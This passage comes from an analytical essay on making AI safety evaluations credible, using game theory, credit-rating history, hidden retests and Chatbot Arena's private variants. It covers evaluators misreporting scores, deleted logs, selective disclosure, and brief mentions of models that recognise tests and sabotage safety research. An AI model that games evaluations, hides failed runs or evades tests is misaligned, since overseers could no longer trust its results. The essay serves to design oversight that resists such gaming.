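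| Preserved logs | Editing or deleting records afterwards | Leaving a run out of the logs, or making only a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability |
| Replication by a second team | Inventing a result far from what the test gives | Small exaggerations, and errors that both teams share |
| Cryptographic proof of the model's identity | Testing a safer model than the one named | Misreporting the result, or changing the model's tools and safeguards later |

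A 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back projects, describes software called PRML that timestamps the plan for a test. PRML puts the pass mark, the dataset and other details of the test into a file, then computes a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. An independent authority dates the code, so anyone can later check that the file existed before the test. The proposer says this shows only that the pass mark was set first, not that the result is correct. PRML also can't yet tie the file to evidence from the run itself.

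A reader can work out the decision rule in only 3 of 29 published case studies from a Singaporean programme for testing AI systems, and only one gives a numerical pass mark, according to a proposer who is seeking money to fix the problem. The proposal also includes a fair objection from an assurance firm, which says its assessment plans already set the criteria before testing starts.

In the running example, timestamping a pass mark of 0.6 does not make passes more believable when the evaluator sees the exact margin. The evaluator can no longer lower the pass mark for a model that scored 0.5, but it can still falsely report a score of 0.65. In Li and Xu's terms, a timestamped plan is evidence for premise 1, that the evaluator announced a particular test in advance. It doesn't affect premise 3, which is about the report, unless somebody can also check the score.

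One way to check a reported score is to preserve the test logs. The evaluator can store a hash of each transcript with an outside party as the test runs, and an inspector can later request a sample of transcripts and compare them with the hashes. If everyone knows that the logs exist, refusing to show them looks suspicious. If an inspector can reliably detect a false score this way, there is no need to hide near misses from the evaluator.

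A second team that repeats the test can catch misreporting only if it shifts the result by more than honest tests ordinarily vary. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all tasks, and two honest teams each try 20 of them. Their success counts will differ by four or more about 27% of the time, so an evaluator that adds or removes three successes is fairly safe. With 200 tasks each, a proportional gap of 40 would be four standard deviations and would almost never occur by chance. Replication also does little good if the same developer pays both teams and both hope for more work.

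Proof of the model's identity matters because a developer could submit one version for testing and release another. The signed statement from Schnabl and colleagues' sealed hardware covers both the model and the result, so the evaluator can't misstate either to anyone who checks the signature. If it covered only the model, the evaluator would be as free to lie about the score as before. The statement doesn't reveal how many other sealed runs took place, a problem the section on repeated tests discusses. It also applies only to the model as tested, so the signature stays valid even if the developer later gives the same model internet access or removes a safety filter.

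## Release decisions with more than two options

A release decision is rarely a plain yes or no, because it also covers whether the model has internet access or a safety filter. A regulator or board can demand stronger safeguards, limit access to vetted customers, delay the release, or restrict the model to use inside the developer's company. Premise 6 excludes these options. Including them makes a third grade, besides pass and fail, believable in some cases, depending mainly on whether the evaluator itself ever prefers a middle option.

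### When the evaluator always wants more or none

Li and Xu extend their two-grade theorem to a second party that chooses the scale of a project, such as a board deciding how much to invest (Proposition 2). The scale a can be any non-negative number, and the evaluator gains u(θ) × a. The second party's gain rises linearly with θ, so its choice depends only on the average margin it expects, and it never chooses a smaller scale when that average is higher.

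The proof is the same as for a yes/no decision, with the average scale of release in place of the chance of acceptance. An evaluator that expects to gain wants the largest scale it can get, whether the news is mildly good or excellent.

This version of the theorem rules out more than the original because an honest evaluator can use many more than two grades when the second party also chooses the scale of the release. If the choice is only yes or no and the second party's standard is public, even an honest evaluator needs only two.

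Suppose a regulator decides what share of potential users may access a model, and its best choice is the average margin minus 0.4. It would admit 10% of users at a margin of 0.5 and 50% at 0.9. As before, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the evaluator gains θ times the share admitted.

- An evaluator bound to report the exact margin earns 0.072.
- An evaluator that is free to lie does best with a pass/fail test that has a cut-off near 0.51. Passing models average about 0.76, the regulator admits 36% of users, and the evaluator earns 0.066.
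- If the evaluator is free to lie and sees the exact margin, it passes everything above zero. The regulator then admits only 10% of users, and the evaluator earns 0.025.

Some real options fit this pattern. Halving the number of users roughly halves both the benefit and the harm, if each user adds about the same amount of each. Delay also fits, as long as nobody learns anything in the meantime, because it reduces the benefit of a good release and the harm of a bad one by the same proportion.

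The proof assumes that the evaluator wants the same release decision after mildly good news as after excellent news, and safeguards usually violate this assumption. A filter that blocks most requests about pathogens and few others removes more harm than benefit. An evaluator might therefore want a very safe model released openly, a doubtful one released with the filter, and a dangerous one not released at all. It would then want the filter after mildly good news but open release after excellent news.

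### When the evaluator wants only a little more

The standard model of a speaker who wants a little more than the listener comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The speaker knows the state exactly and commits to nothing. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. If both sides play the equilibrium with the most intervals, the listener does better as their preferences become more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

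In the simplest case, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the second party chooses a level of access a. The second party loses (a − θ)², so it wants a to equal θ. The evaluator loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants a to equal θ + b.

The evaluator can't credibly report an exact score here, because if the second party believed every score, the evaluator would add b to each one. Wide grades can be credible because overstating by a whole grade may raise access by more than the evaluator wants.

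Suppose one grade covers an interval of length L, and the next grade up covers an interval of length M. The second party responds to each with the midpoint of its interval. At the boundary t between them, the evaluator must be indifferent, so its preferred level, t + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

½[(t − L/2) + (t + M/2)] = t + b, which gives M = L + 4b.

Each grade is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. The lengths of N grades have to add up to 1, so the lowest has length

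[1 − 2N(N − 1)b] ÷ N.

This is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. At most three grades are possible at a bias of 0.05, two at 0.1, and one at 0.25 or above, where the grade conveys no information.

At a bias of 0.05, the three grades have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cut-offs fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. The second party responds with access levels of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. For a model at 0.47, the evaluator wants access of about 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73. For any model below 0.47, it prefers 0.30 to 0.73, so it has no reason to exaggerate by giving the top grade.

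The top grade covers more than half the range, while the bottom grade covers about an eighth. An evaluator that leans towards release can therefore be fairly precise about bad models but only vague about good ones.

Here b is a distance on the scale of access, so a bias of 0.1 means wanting access ten percentage points wider than the second party does. In the running example, b was an extra payoff from release, so the limit of 0.25 can't be applied to a yes/no decision.

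More options can also protect the second party from being steered. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on organisations, points out that in Crawford and Sobel's model bias only destroys information, and the action that follows is unbiased. With only two actions, the speaker can also persuade. In the running example, this persuasion leads the strict second party to accept some models below its own standard.

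The limits on the number of grades assume an evaluator that lies skilfully. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the speaker's position and found that they revealed far more than the theory allows. The models mostly reported the true state plus their bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it. At a bias of 0.12, where the theory permits at most two grades, their messages scored an average of 0.82, excluding one model that often broke the required format. On this scale, full disclosure scores 1 and the two-grade equilibrium scores 0.18. However, when the prompt stated the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the reasoning models named a correct interval in between 20% and 99% of messages. The payoffs existed only in the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about an organisation whose income depends on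 the answer.

### When the evaluator also chooses the test

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker knows the state from the start. An evaluator that commits to a test can instead arrange to see only a grade, which greatly increases the number of grades the second party can believe.

If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into equal grades of width w, an evaluator that knows only the grade, whose average is m, wants an access level of m + b. Reporting that grade honestly produces access of m, while reporting the next grade up produces m + w. The evaluator stays honest if m + w is at least as far from m + b as m is, which means w ≥ 2b.

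| Bias b | Believable grades if the evaluator sees the state | Believable grades if it sees only the grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

The gain comes from hiding near misses, as it did with the pass/fail test. But a sealed test can have more than two grades. It can have ten, for example, if the evaluator is only slightly biased and the second party has finely spaced options to choose from.

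*Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) studies the same kind of restriction on an expert's information. Earlier work had found that when the two sides' preferences are close, the listener does better by handing the decision to a fully informed expert than by asking for advice. Ivanov shows that the reverse is true when the expert's information is made less precise. This matches the numbers above. At a bias of 0.05, the second party's average squared error is about 0.016 with Crawford and Sobel's three grades, 0.0025 if it lets an informed evaluator decide, and 0.0008 with ten sealed grades.

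A test with equal intervals is easy to calculate but may not be the best one for the evaluator. Kreutzkamp and Lou show that the best test can have a "bi-pooling" structure, in which two results can come from the same interval of states.

Requiring the speaker to spend resources on information can have a similar effect to sealing. In Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), a speaker that must do this passes on everything it learns, because it has no reason to spend resources learning a distinction it would hide. This is little help with AI agents, because running the test already produces the transcripts.

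Lyu and Suen find that the best test can be either more or less informative than the one an evaluator bound to be honest would choose. It is less informative when the two sides' gains move in opposite directions, because the evaluator then cannot convey any information, while one bound to be honest would usually still run a useful test.

The opposite can happen when the evaluator prefers a middle option in every state (Lyu and Suen, Proposition 6). Suppose an evaluator also sells the monitoring software that developers need for a safeguarded release, so it always prefers a safeguarded release. Of every 100 models, 20 are safe and 80 are dangerous, and the gains per model are as follows.

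| Decision | Evaluator, safe model | Evaluator, dangerous model | Regulator, safe model | Regulator, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 1 | −3 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Release with safeguards | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the regulator is willing to release a model with safeguards if it is at least 40% likely to be safe, and openly if it is at least 80% likely to be safe.

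An evaluator that had to report honestly would pass all 20 safe models and 30 of the dangerous ones. Exactly 40% of the passing models are then safe, so the regulator releases all 50 with safeguards. The evaluator earns 70 and the regulator gains nothing. Without that requirement the test is useless, because the evaluator would also report a pass for the other 50 dangerous models.

The evaluator can instead choose a stricter test that passes the 20 safe models and only 5 dangerous ones. Then 80% of passing models are safe, and the regulator is indifferent between safeguards and open release. Suppose the regulator chooses open release a quarter of the time and safeguards the rest of the time. An evaluator that reports a pass for a model it knows to be dangerous then expects ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0, so it gains nothing by lying. The evaluator earns 35 and the regulator gains 10.

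The evaluator stays honest because an exaggerated report might lead the regulator to go further than the evaluator wants. The regulator doesn't have to choose at random, as long as the evaluator believes there is a one in four chance of open release. Lyu and Suen's own example is a policy maker who always prefers a small carbon tax. He is deterred from exaggerating because an alarming research report might lead the public to choose a high tax, his least favourite policy when climate risk is low.

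### A release ladder

Suppose again that safety margins are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that a regulator chooses between open release, release with safeguards and no release. At a margin of θ, open release is worth θ to the evaluator, as before. Safeguards halve the benefits and harms of release and prevent a further 0.2 of harm, so a safeguarded release is worth θ/2 + 0.2. The evaluator therefore prefers open release above a margin of 0.4, safeguards between −0.4 and 0.4, and no release below −0.4.

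The regulator values each kind of release as if the margin were 0.4 lower, and the evaluator knows this. The regulator wants an average margin of at least 0.8 for open release and at least 0 for release with safeguards.

The evaluator's best test has cut-offs at −0.4 and 0.6, and shows it only the grade.

| Grade | Share of models | Average margin | Evaluator's gain from open release | Evaluator's gain with safeguards | Regulator's choice |
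|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Open release |
| Middle | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Safeguards |
| Bottom | 30% | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.15 | No release |

In every row, the evaluator prefers the action the regulator will take if the report is honest. The regulator can believe a middle grade because an evaluator that reported a middle-grade model as "top" would get an open release worth 0.1 instead of a safeguarded one worth 0.25. The test gives the evaluator an expected value of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.285, and requiring honest reporting would not increase it.

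The best pass/fail test passes every model above −0.4 for release with safeguards, which gives the evaluator 0.245. Adding a third grade therefore raises the payoff of an evaluator that is free to lie by 0.04, whereas such an evaluator could not gain from a third grade in the yes/no version of the running example. The regulator gains 0.105 from either test, because the top grade leaves it only just willing to release openly.

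If the evaluator sees the exact margin, the top grade no longer works. The evaluator reports "top" for every model above 0.4. Those models average 0.7, so the regulator insists on safeguards for all of them, and the evaluator is back to 0.245. If the regulator were only 0.3 more demanding than the evaluator, instead of 0.4, all three grades would work even if the evaluator saw the exact margin. With sealed tests, three grades can work as long as the difference between regulator and evaluator is just under 0.6 or less.

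The middle grade also depends on what the safeguards do. If they halved benefits and harms but prevented no extra harm, Proposition 2 would apply and the evaluator would want open release for every model with a positive margin. In this example, a middle grade is believable only if the safeguards prevent extra harm worth at least 0.1. At 0.3 or more, the regulator would never choose open release, so the top grade would serve no purpose.

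"Internal use only" may be a poor middle option by this measure. It keeps the model away from malicious outsiders, but the sabotage of safety research that the UK's AI Security Institute tested for would happen inside the company. If sabotage is the main worry, restricting a model to internal use may reduce the benefits more than the harms. The evaluator would then never prefer it to both open release and no release, so nobody could rely on a grade that recommended it.

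Which grades the evaluator is tempted to misreport depends on which releases earn it a bonus. Suppose it gets a bonus only for open release, perhaps because its client loses customers when it adds safeguards. With the cut-offs in the table, a bonus above 0.15 makes the evaluator report middle-grade models as "top". Moving the lower cut-off down to −0.6 raises this limit to 0.2, above which no test can support all three grades. If the evaluator instead gets a bonus for any release, with or without safeguards, a bonus above 0.15 makes it report bottom-grade models as "middle", because it would rather see them released with safeguards than stopped. This bonus doesn't affect the choice between "top" and "middle".

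## Repeated evaluation, retesting and several tests

Li and Xu's theorem covers one test on one occasion (premise 8). In practice, the same evaluator often returns, and one that expects to test next year's models has a reason for honesty that the theorem leaves out. A developer can also ask for a retest, and a frontier model usually faces many tests.

### When a lie costs future trust

In the yes/no version of the running example, the honest three-grade test is worth 0.20 per model to the evaluator, and the best pass/fail test is worth 0.16. Suppose regulators believe all three grades until they catch the evaluator in a lie, and only its pass/fail tests after that. Reporting a middle-grade model as "top" gains the evaluator 0.2, as before. If regulators catch the lie, the evaluator loses the difference between the two tests, 0.04, in every later round.

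Whether the lie pays depends on the *discount factor* δ, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is below 1 if the evaluator is impatient or might not get another contract. If regulators catch every lie, honesty pays when

0.2 ≤ 0.04 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.04 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 5/6.

If they catch only one lie in four, δ must be at least 20/21. Even a perfectly patient evaluator with an 80% chance of getting the next contract has a δ of only 0.8, which is below both figures.

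These figures assume that regulators never forgive a lie and never accuse an honest evaluator. Permanent distrust isn't essential. If regulators catch every lie, an evaluator with a δ of 0.95 stays honest even if they start trusting it again after six rounds. False accusations do more damage. Suppose regulators catch a false "top" with probability c and wrongly condemn an honest "top" with probability f, perhaps because a safe model happened to be involved in an accident. With permanent distrust, the condition becomes

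δ ≥ 0.2 ÷ [0.2 + 0.04(c − f)].

If c is one in four and f is one in ten, δ must be about 0.97. If falsely and honestly graded models look the same after release, c equals f and no amount of patience is enough.

A good pass/fail test also gives the evaluator less reason to protect its reputation, because it can still use the test if regulators stop trusting its grades. If regulators instead ignored everything an evaluator reported after they caught it lying, the evaluator would lose 0.20 per round, and a δ of ½ would keep it honest when they catch every lie.

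### How much a public record can do

Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask when a seller's wish to be believed in future can fully replace a duty to report honestly. They study a seller who advises a series of customers, each of whom can see how his earlier advice turned out. A patient seller does as well as one bound to an announced policy only if customers learn the quality of past goods without error and the seller's best policy assigns a single message to each quality, without randomizing.

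The three-grade test satisfies the condition about messages, because each margin falls in exactly one grade. The prosecutor's investigation does not, because it randomly clears some innocent defendants and incriminates others.

In Best and Quigley's example, one third of goods are high quality, and customers buy a recommended good if it has at least an even chance of being high quality. A seller who could commit to a policy would recommend every high-quality good and half of the others, and sell two thirds of his stock. If he cannot commit, customers have to punish each bad recommendation enough to cancel his profit on it, or he would recommend everything. His net gain is then only the one third he earns from high-quality goods. If customers' reviews are right 90% of the time, customers also punish some honest recommendations, and his average gain falls to about 0.30.

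Showing customers less of a seller's record can help. Best and Quigley propose a "review aggregator" that publishes only a good or bad rating. It checks the seller's advice against outcomes over a long period and, if he fails, gives him a bad rating for a fixed time. Customers don't know when the next check is due. Luck averages out over a long enough period, so an honest seller almost never fails and can earn nearly as much as if he were bound to his policy. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, also finds that coarse summaries can support persuasion without costly punishments.

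A 2002 rule for American stockbrokers resembles this. It made brokerages publish how often they gave each recommendation. Best and Quigley cite research finding that "Buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and that share prices responded more strongly to them.

AI evaluators test too few frontier models for a count of "top" reports to reveal dishonesty quickly. In the running example, an honest evaluator reports "top" for 20% of models, and a dishonest one that inflates every middle grade to "top" reports it for 40%. Over 40 tests, which would take eight years at five models a year, a rule that flags any evaluator with 13 or more "top" reports would wrongly flag the honest evaluator about 4% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 87% of the time.

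### What happened to the rating agencies' reputations

After the subprime crisis, critics accused credit-rating agencies of deliberately overrating complex securities. The agencies replied that doing so would have put their reputation at risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined this reply with a formal model and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If rating those products is a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

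Suppose the evaluator in the running example also earns 0.1 per round from other work, which it would lose along with its reputation. If regulators are certain to catch a lie, the lie costs it 0.14 in each later round, and it will report honestly if δ is at least 0.59. If the release business grows tenfold and the other work does not, the evaluator gains 2 from a lie and loses 0.5 in each later round, so δ has to be at least 0.8. An evaluator that earns most of its income from a few frontier developers' contracts likewise needs a higher δ to stay honest.

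The value of a good reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* points out that, for a rating agency, this value depends on fees, default rates and competition for analysts, all of which vary between booms and recessions. An AI evaluator would similarly be most tempted to misreport when fees are high and released models rarely cause visible harm.

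Economists disagree about how badly reputation failed. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation does lead agencies to make sound assessments, and that the remaining distortion arises because those who buy ratings need not reveal them. Some data support Mathis and colleagues, since the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose over the eight years before their study, other things being equal. But even a perfectly honest evaluator cannot by itself solve the problem Cole and Cooley identify, because its client can keep an unwelcome result private and try again.

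### Hidden retests

Suppose an unsafe model passes a test one time in ten by luck. If the developer can repeat the test and show only a pass, the model has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once in five independent tries and a 65% chance in ten. The table assumes that half of all models are safe and that safe models always pass.

| Hidden tries | Unsafe models that get a pass to show | Chance that a model with a pass is safe | Luck allowed per try to keep false passes at 10% |
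|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 1.0% |

Retests matter in this way only if the developer or evaluator cannot forge results. An evaluator that is free to lie, as in Li and Xu's model, doesn't need a lucky pass because it can report a pass whatever the result.

Retests harm Li and Xu's evaluator differently, by giving it too much information. After a model fails a sealed test at the 0.6 cut-off, one secret rerun with the cut-off at zero would show whether the margin is positive. If regulators suspect such reruns, the evaluator's gain drops to 0.125, the same as if it had seen the exact margin. Repeating a noisy test at the same cut-off has a similar effect, because a model that passes four times in ten is probably closer to the cut-off than one that never passes. A sealed test therefore needs a limit on the number of runs as well as a sealed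 score.

### When selective disclosure does no harm

If results are verifiable, the receiver can sometimes allow for hidden retests without knowing how many took place. Arieli and Stewart study a sender who runs experiments in private and chooses which results to disclose, but cannot alter them. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. They prove that the sender can still do as well as she would with full commitment if two conditions hold.

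- She can always run at least one experiment.
- The receiver has a "punishing action", a response that she likes no better, in any state, than any action he would take under full commitment.

The punishing action stops her from showing him an unexpected kind of experiment. If she always wants release, refusal is such an action.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it if the chance that it is good is at least ¾. Under full commitment, the seller would use a test that passes every good product and one in three bad ones. Of 12 products, 6 good ones and 2 bad ones would pass, so a product that passes would have a ¾ chance of being good, just enough for the customer to adopt it.

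Now suppose that after each run the seller has an even chance of being able to run the test again, which gives her two runs on average. She can choose a stricter test that passes only one bad product in five on each run, repeat it as often as she can, and show a single pass if she gets one. Over all the hidden runs, one bad product in three still gets a pass. The customer, who knows the odds but not the number of runs, adopts the same 8 products out of 12. A single pass now has to be stronger evidence, which is consistent with the last column of the table.

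In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) reached a less favourable result for some cases. Their sender runs one experiment whose result everyone sees, and may then run more in private. Their example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and conceal or delay bad findings. Even a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee disclosure. In research they cite, companies and other sponsors submitted results on time for only 41% of 4,209 trials that had to report to the American drug regulator.

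Their main example has three possible responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Call them no release, limited release and open release. The regulator wants at least a one in three chance that a model is safe for limited release, and at least two in three for open release. Of 12 models, 6 are safe. The best public test divides them into two groups:

- a strong group with 4 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, which gets open release
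- a weak group with 2 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, which gets limited release.

The evaluator earns an average of 2.5 when everyone knows it ran no other test. But suppose there is a 50% chance that it can secretly run a conclusive test on a weak-group model and disclose the result only if it is good. On average, one of the two safe models is then proven safe, which leaves only one safe model among the remaining five. The regulator therefore refuses all five, and the evaluator's average falls to 1.75. An evaluator that isn't hiding a bad result also loses, because it cannot prove that it isn't.

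The evaluator can recover part of this loss by using its extra run on something uninformative and disclosing that, which proves it has nothing left to hide. If the regulator knows exactly how many extra tests are possible, this removes the problem completely. But if the regulator is sufficiently unsure about the number, Dai and colleagues prove that the sender may fall short of its full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. (In an earlier version, they also give an example with only a few possible numbers in which it loses nothing.)

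The problem arises only if some public result leaves the sender wanting to prove more. In the courtroom example, an incriminating result already leads to a conviction and a clearing result proves innocence, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from secret extra tests. With a weak-group model, the sender could gain from them, because proof that the model is safe would move it from limited to open release.

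Arieli and Stewart's basic result would also cover this three-way choice, but only because it lets the regulator form any belief after an unexpected disclosure. The regulator could refuse a model despite conclusive proof that it is safe, simply because the evaluator wasn't supposed to run that test. If beliefs have to respect the evidence, Arieli and Stewart need a condition, which matches the one in Dai and colleagues' paper when the evaluator always ranks the responses the same way.

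By the same reasoning, a clean cut-off protects the middle grade in the running example if results are verifiable. Every middle-grade model has a margin below 0.6, so no further true evidence could satisfy a strict regulator, who needs an average of 0.8. But real tests are noisy, and some models with a middle grade will deserve a top one. Developers then have a reason to keep retesting those models, and regulators have a reason to question any middle grade reported without a record of other attempts.

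### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selective disclosure has already affected a prominent AI leaderboard. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that it had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete there.)

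To measure the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so this gap is unsurprising. If those margins are 95% ranges, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level.

Companies gain more by submitting variants that differ from each other. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, so the effect of selection is hard to isolate. The paper's simulation doesn't settle the size of that effect either, because the text reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

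This can inflate a ranking and mislead readers even if the Arena counts every vote correctly. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a disclosed number of variants at a time, such as three. Both measures also follow from the theory, because they would let readers discount a good score by the number of attempts behind it.

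### Statistics that allow for repeated looks

A statistical rule can allow for retests by combining all the results. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, apply such a rule to AI systems that draft an answer, then check and revise it until they decide to release it. Releasing the first answer with a good score causes the same problem as stopping at the first pass. Cho and Sun prove that if each check has at least a 10% chance of a false pass, ten checks have at least a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of producing one.

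Their solution keeps a running total of the evidence, called an *e-process*. Suppose an unsafe model passes one try in ten and a safe one passes half its tries. The total starts at 1. After each pass, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and after each failure by 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5/9. For an unsafe model, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1,

so the total has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that an unsafe model's total has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however long the testing lasts and whenever the evaluator decides to stop.

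If the evaluator approves a model once its total reaches 20, two passes in a row are enough, because they bring the total to 25. One pass in five tries leaves the total at about 0.48, so a single lucky pass no longer helps.

The guarantee holds only if the record is complete. An evaluator that deletes the four failures can report a total of 5 instead of 0.48. It could also start ten separate counts and publish only one that reached 20, which would give an unsafe model up to a 40% chance of approval. The preserved logs discussed earlier could prevent this, but only if they cover every run, including the developer's tests of slightly different versions.

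The evaluator must also know how well unsafe models can score. Cho and Sun estimate this from a pool of failures that scored unusually well, and their guarantee assumes that new failures won't tend to look better than those in the pool. For model releases, the pool would consist of known unsafe models that nearly passed. A new model that is better than any of them at recognising tests could violate that assumption.

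### Why ten pass/fail tests don't make one pass/fail test

Developers and evaluators usually run more than one test. They might run ten, covering biological weapons, hacking, sabotage and so on, and report a pass or fail for each. The combined report can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms, so it is graded even though each result is binary.

Li and Xu's argument therefore applies to the whole list of results. Take two sealed tests of the same safety margin, with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.6. A model can fail both, pass only the easier one, or pass both. These outcomes correspond to the bottom, middle and top grades of the three-grade test. An evaluator that is free to lie will report every model that passed the easier test as having passed both.

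A set of binary tests keeps the advantage of a single one only if the evaluator sees just an overall verdict, such as "passed all ten". If the evaluator learned that a model failed only one test, it would know that the model was probably a near miss. The rule for combining the tests also needs careful choice, because if each of ten independent tests wrongly fails 5% of safe models, about 40% of safe models will fail at least one. A developer will then ask to repeat the test its model failed, which brings back the problem of retests.

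Separate results remain believable when they matter to different customers, like the bank and the pharmacy in the earlier example. An evaluator with a battery of tests can therefore tell second parties *which* dangers a model has avoided more credibly than *how many* it has avoided.

### Letting the second party choose the test

An evaluator can also offer several tests and let the second party choose one before anybody runs it. The choice reveals something about the second party's standard, which the evaluator doesn't know. Li and Xu show that this can help when the two sides have opposed interests, like the contractor and the owner described earlier.

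In one worked example, a contractor gains θ from a job and the owner gains λ − θ. θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Most owners are relaxed, with a λ of ⅔, but a few are wary, with a λ of ⅓. The contractor offers two tests.

| Test | Jobs that pass | Share that pass | Average θ of those | Relaxed owner's gain | Wary owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | θ from 0 to 1 | 50% | ½ | 1/12 | 0 (he refuses) |
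| Narrow | θ from 1/12 to 7/12 | 25% | ⅓ | 1/12 | 0 (he breaks even) |

A relaxed owner is equally happy with either test, and Li and Xu assume he chooses the broad one. A wary owner chooses the narrow test because he would refuse anything that passed the broad one. If 5% of owners are wary, the contractor earns about 0.242 from the menu, compared with 0.2375 from the broad test alone. The difference is small because wary owners are rare, but the narrow test allows some deals that they would otherwise refuse.

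For this kind of payoff, Li and Xu prove that the best menu needs at most three tests, however many types of owner there are (Theorem 5). It has one threshold test and up to two interval tests, each of which passes only jobs within a band. Every test on the menu is binary, for the same reason as in Theorem 1. If every owner would refuse the average job without any test, no menu can help.

The need for honesty also limits what the menu can contain. In an example with three types of owner, the contractor would like the most demanding type's test to pass about 53% of jobs. But the failed jobs would then be worth 1/42 to the contractor on average, so it would report them as passes. The test has to pass about 57% of jobs instead, which lowers that average to zero.

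A menu does even more in the running example, where both sides prefer a larger margin. This calculation goes beyond Li and Xu's theorem. Suppose the evaluator lets the regulator choose between two sealed pass/fail tests, with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.6.

- With the lower cut-off, 40% of models pass, with an average margin of 0.6. A lenient regulator gains 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08, and a strict one would refuse.
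- With the higher cut-off, 20% pass, with an average of 0.8. A lenient regulator gains 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.08, and a strict one breaks even.

A lenient regulator is therefore willing to choose the lower cut-off, and a strict one is willing to choose the higher. Raising both cut-offs slightly would give each regulator a definite reason to make that choice. Failing models have a negative average margin under either test, so the evaluator has no reason to lie. The evaluator earns 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 from a lenient regulator and 0.16 from a strict one, or 0.20 on average.

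The honest three-grade test gives the same value and leads to the same releases. Letting the regulator choose between two pass/fail tests therefore recovers the 0.04 that the middle grade adds, without anyone having to enforce honesty. However, the evaluator must run only the test the regulator chose. If it also secretly ran the easier test, it would recognise the models between 0.2 and 0.6 and report them to a strict regulator as passes.

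### Rival evaluators and shopping

Li and Xu leave competition between evaluators as an open question. In the running example, two evaluators can together provide a grade that neither could provide alone. Suppose one wants to release only models with margins above 0.2 and the other only those above 0.6. Both see the exact margin and are free to lie, and the regulator knows what each wants.

Each evaluator recommends the models it wants released. If both recommend a model, its expected margin is 0.8 and either type of regulator accepts. If only the less cautious evaluator recommends it, the expected margin is 0.4 and only a lenient regulator accepts. The more cautious evaluator won't recommend a model at 0.5, because it doesn't want to make that release more likely. The two pass/fail reports therefore convey the three grades truthfully, and nobody has to hide the transcripts.

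This works only if the regulator hears from both evaluators. If the developer can choose its evaluator, it will hire the less cautious one, and if it can hire both in private, it will publish whichever report is better. Showing the best result from five honest evaluators is as misleading as showing the best of five tries with one of them. Cole and Cooley describe this distortion in credit ratings, where the buyer does not have to reveal a rating.

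Second parties who know which evaluator signed a report can protect themselves somewhat by giving less weight to reports from lenient evaluators. They lose this protection if a law treats a pass from any licensed evaluator as equally good. Developers would then have a strong incentive to look for the most lenient evaluator, and strict evaluators would lose business.

Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model for credit ratings, in which a central platform chooses and pays the agency instead of the issuer doing so. An AI regulator could similarly assign evaluators itself. If it leaves the choice to developers, it could at least require them to disclose every evaluation they commission, including those they abandon before a final report.

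### Developers who learn the test

Repeated testing also teaches developers what the tests contain. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, studies a developer that trains its model to maximise a published score. The evaluator is honest and wants models to do well on everything that matters to society, but it doesn't know all the relevant tasks. The developer may know some that the evaluator has missed.

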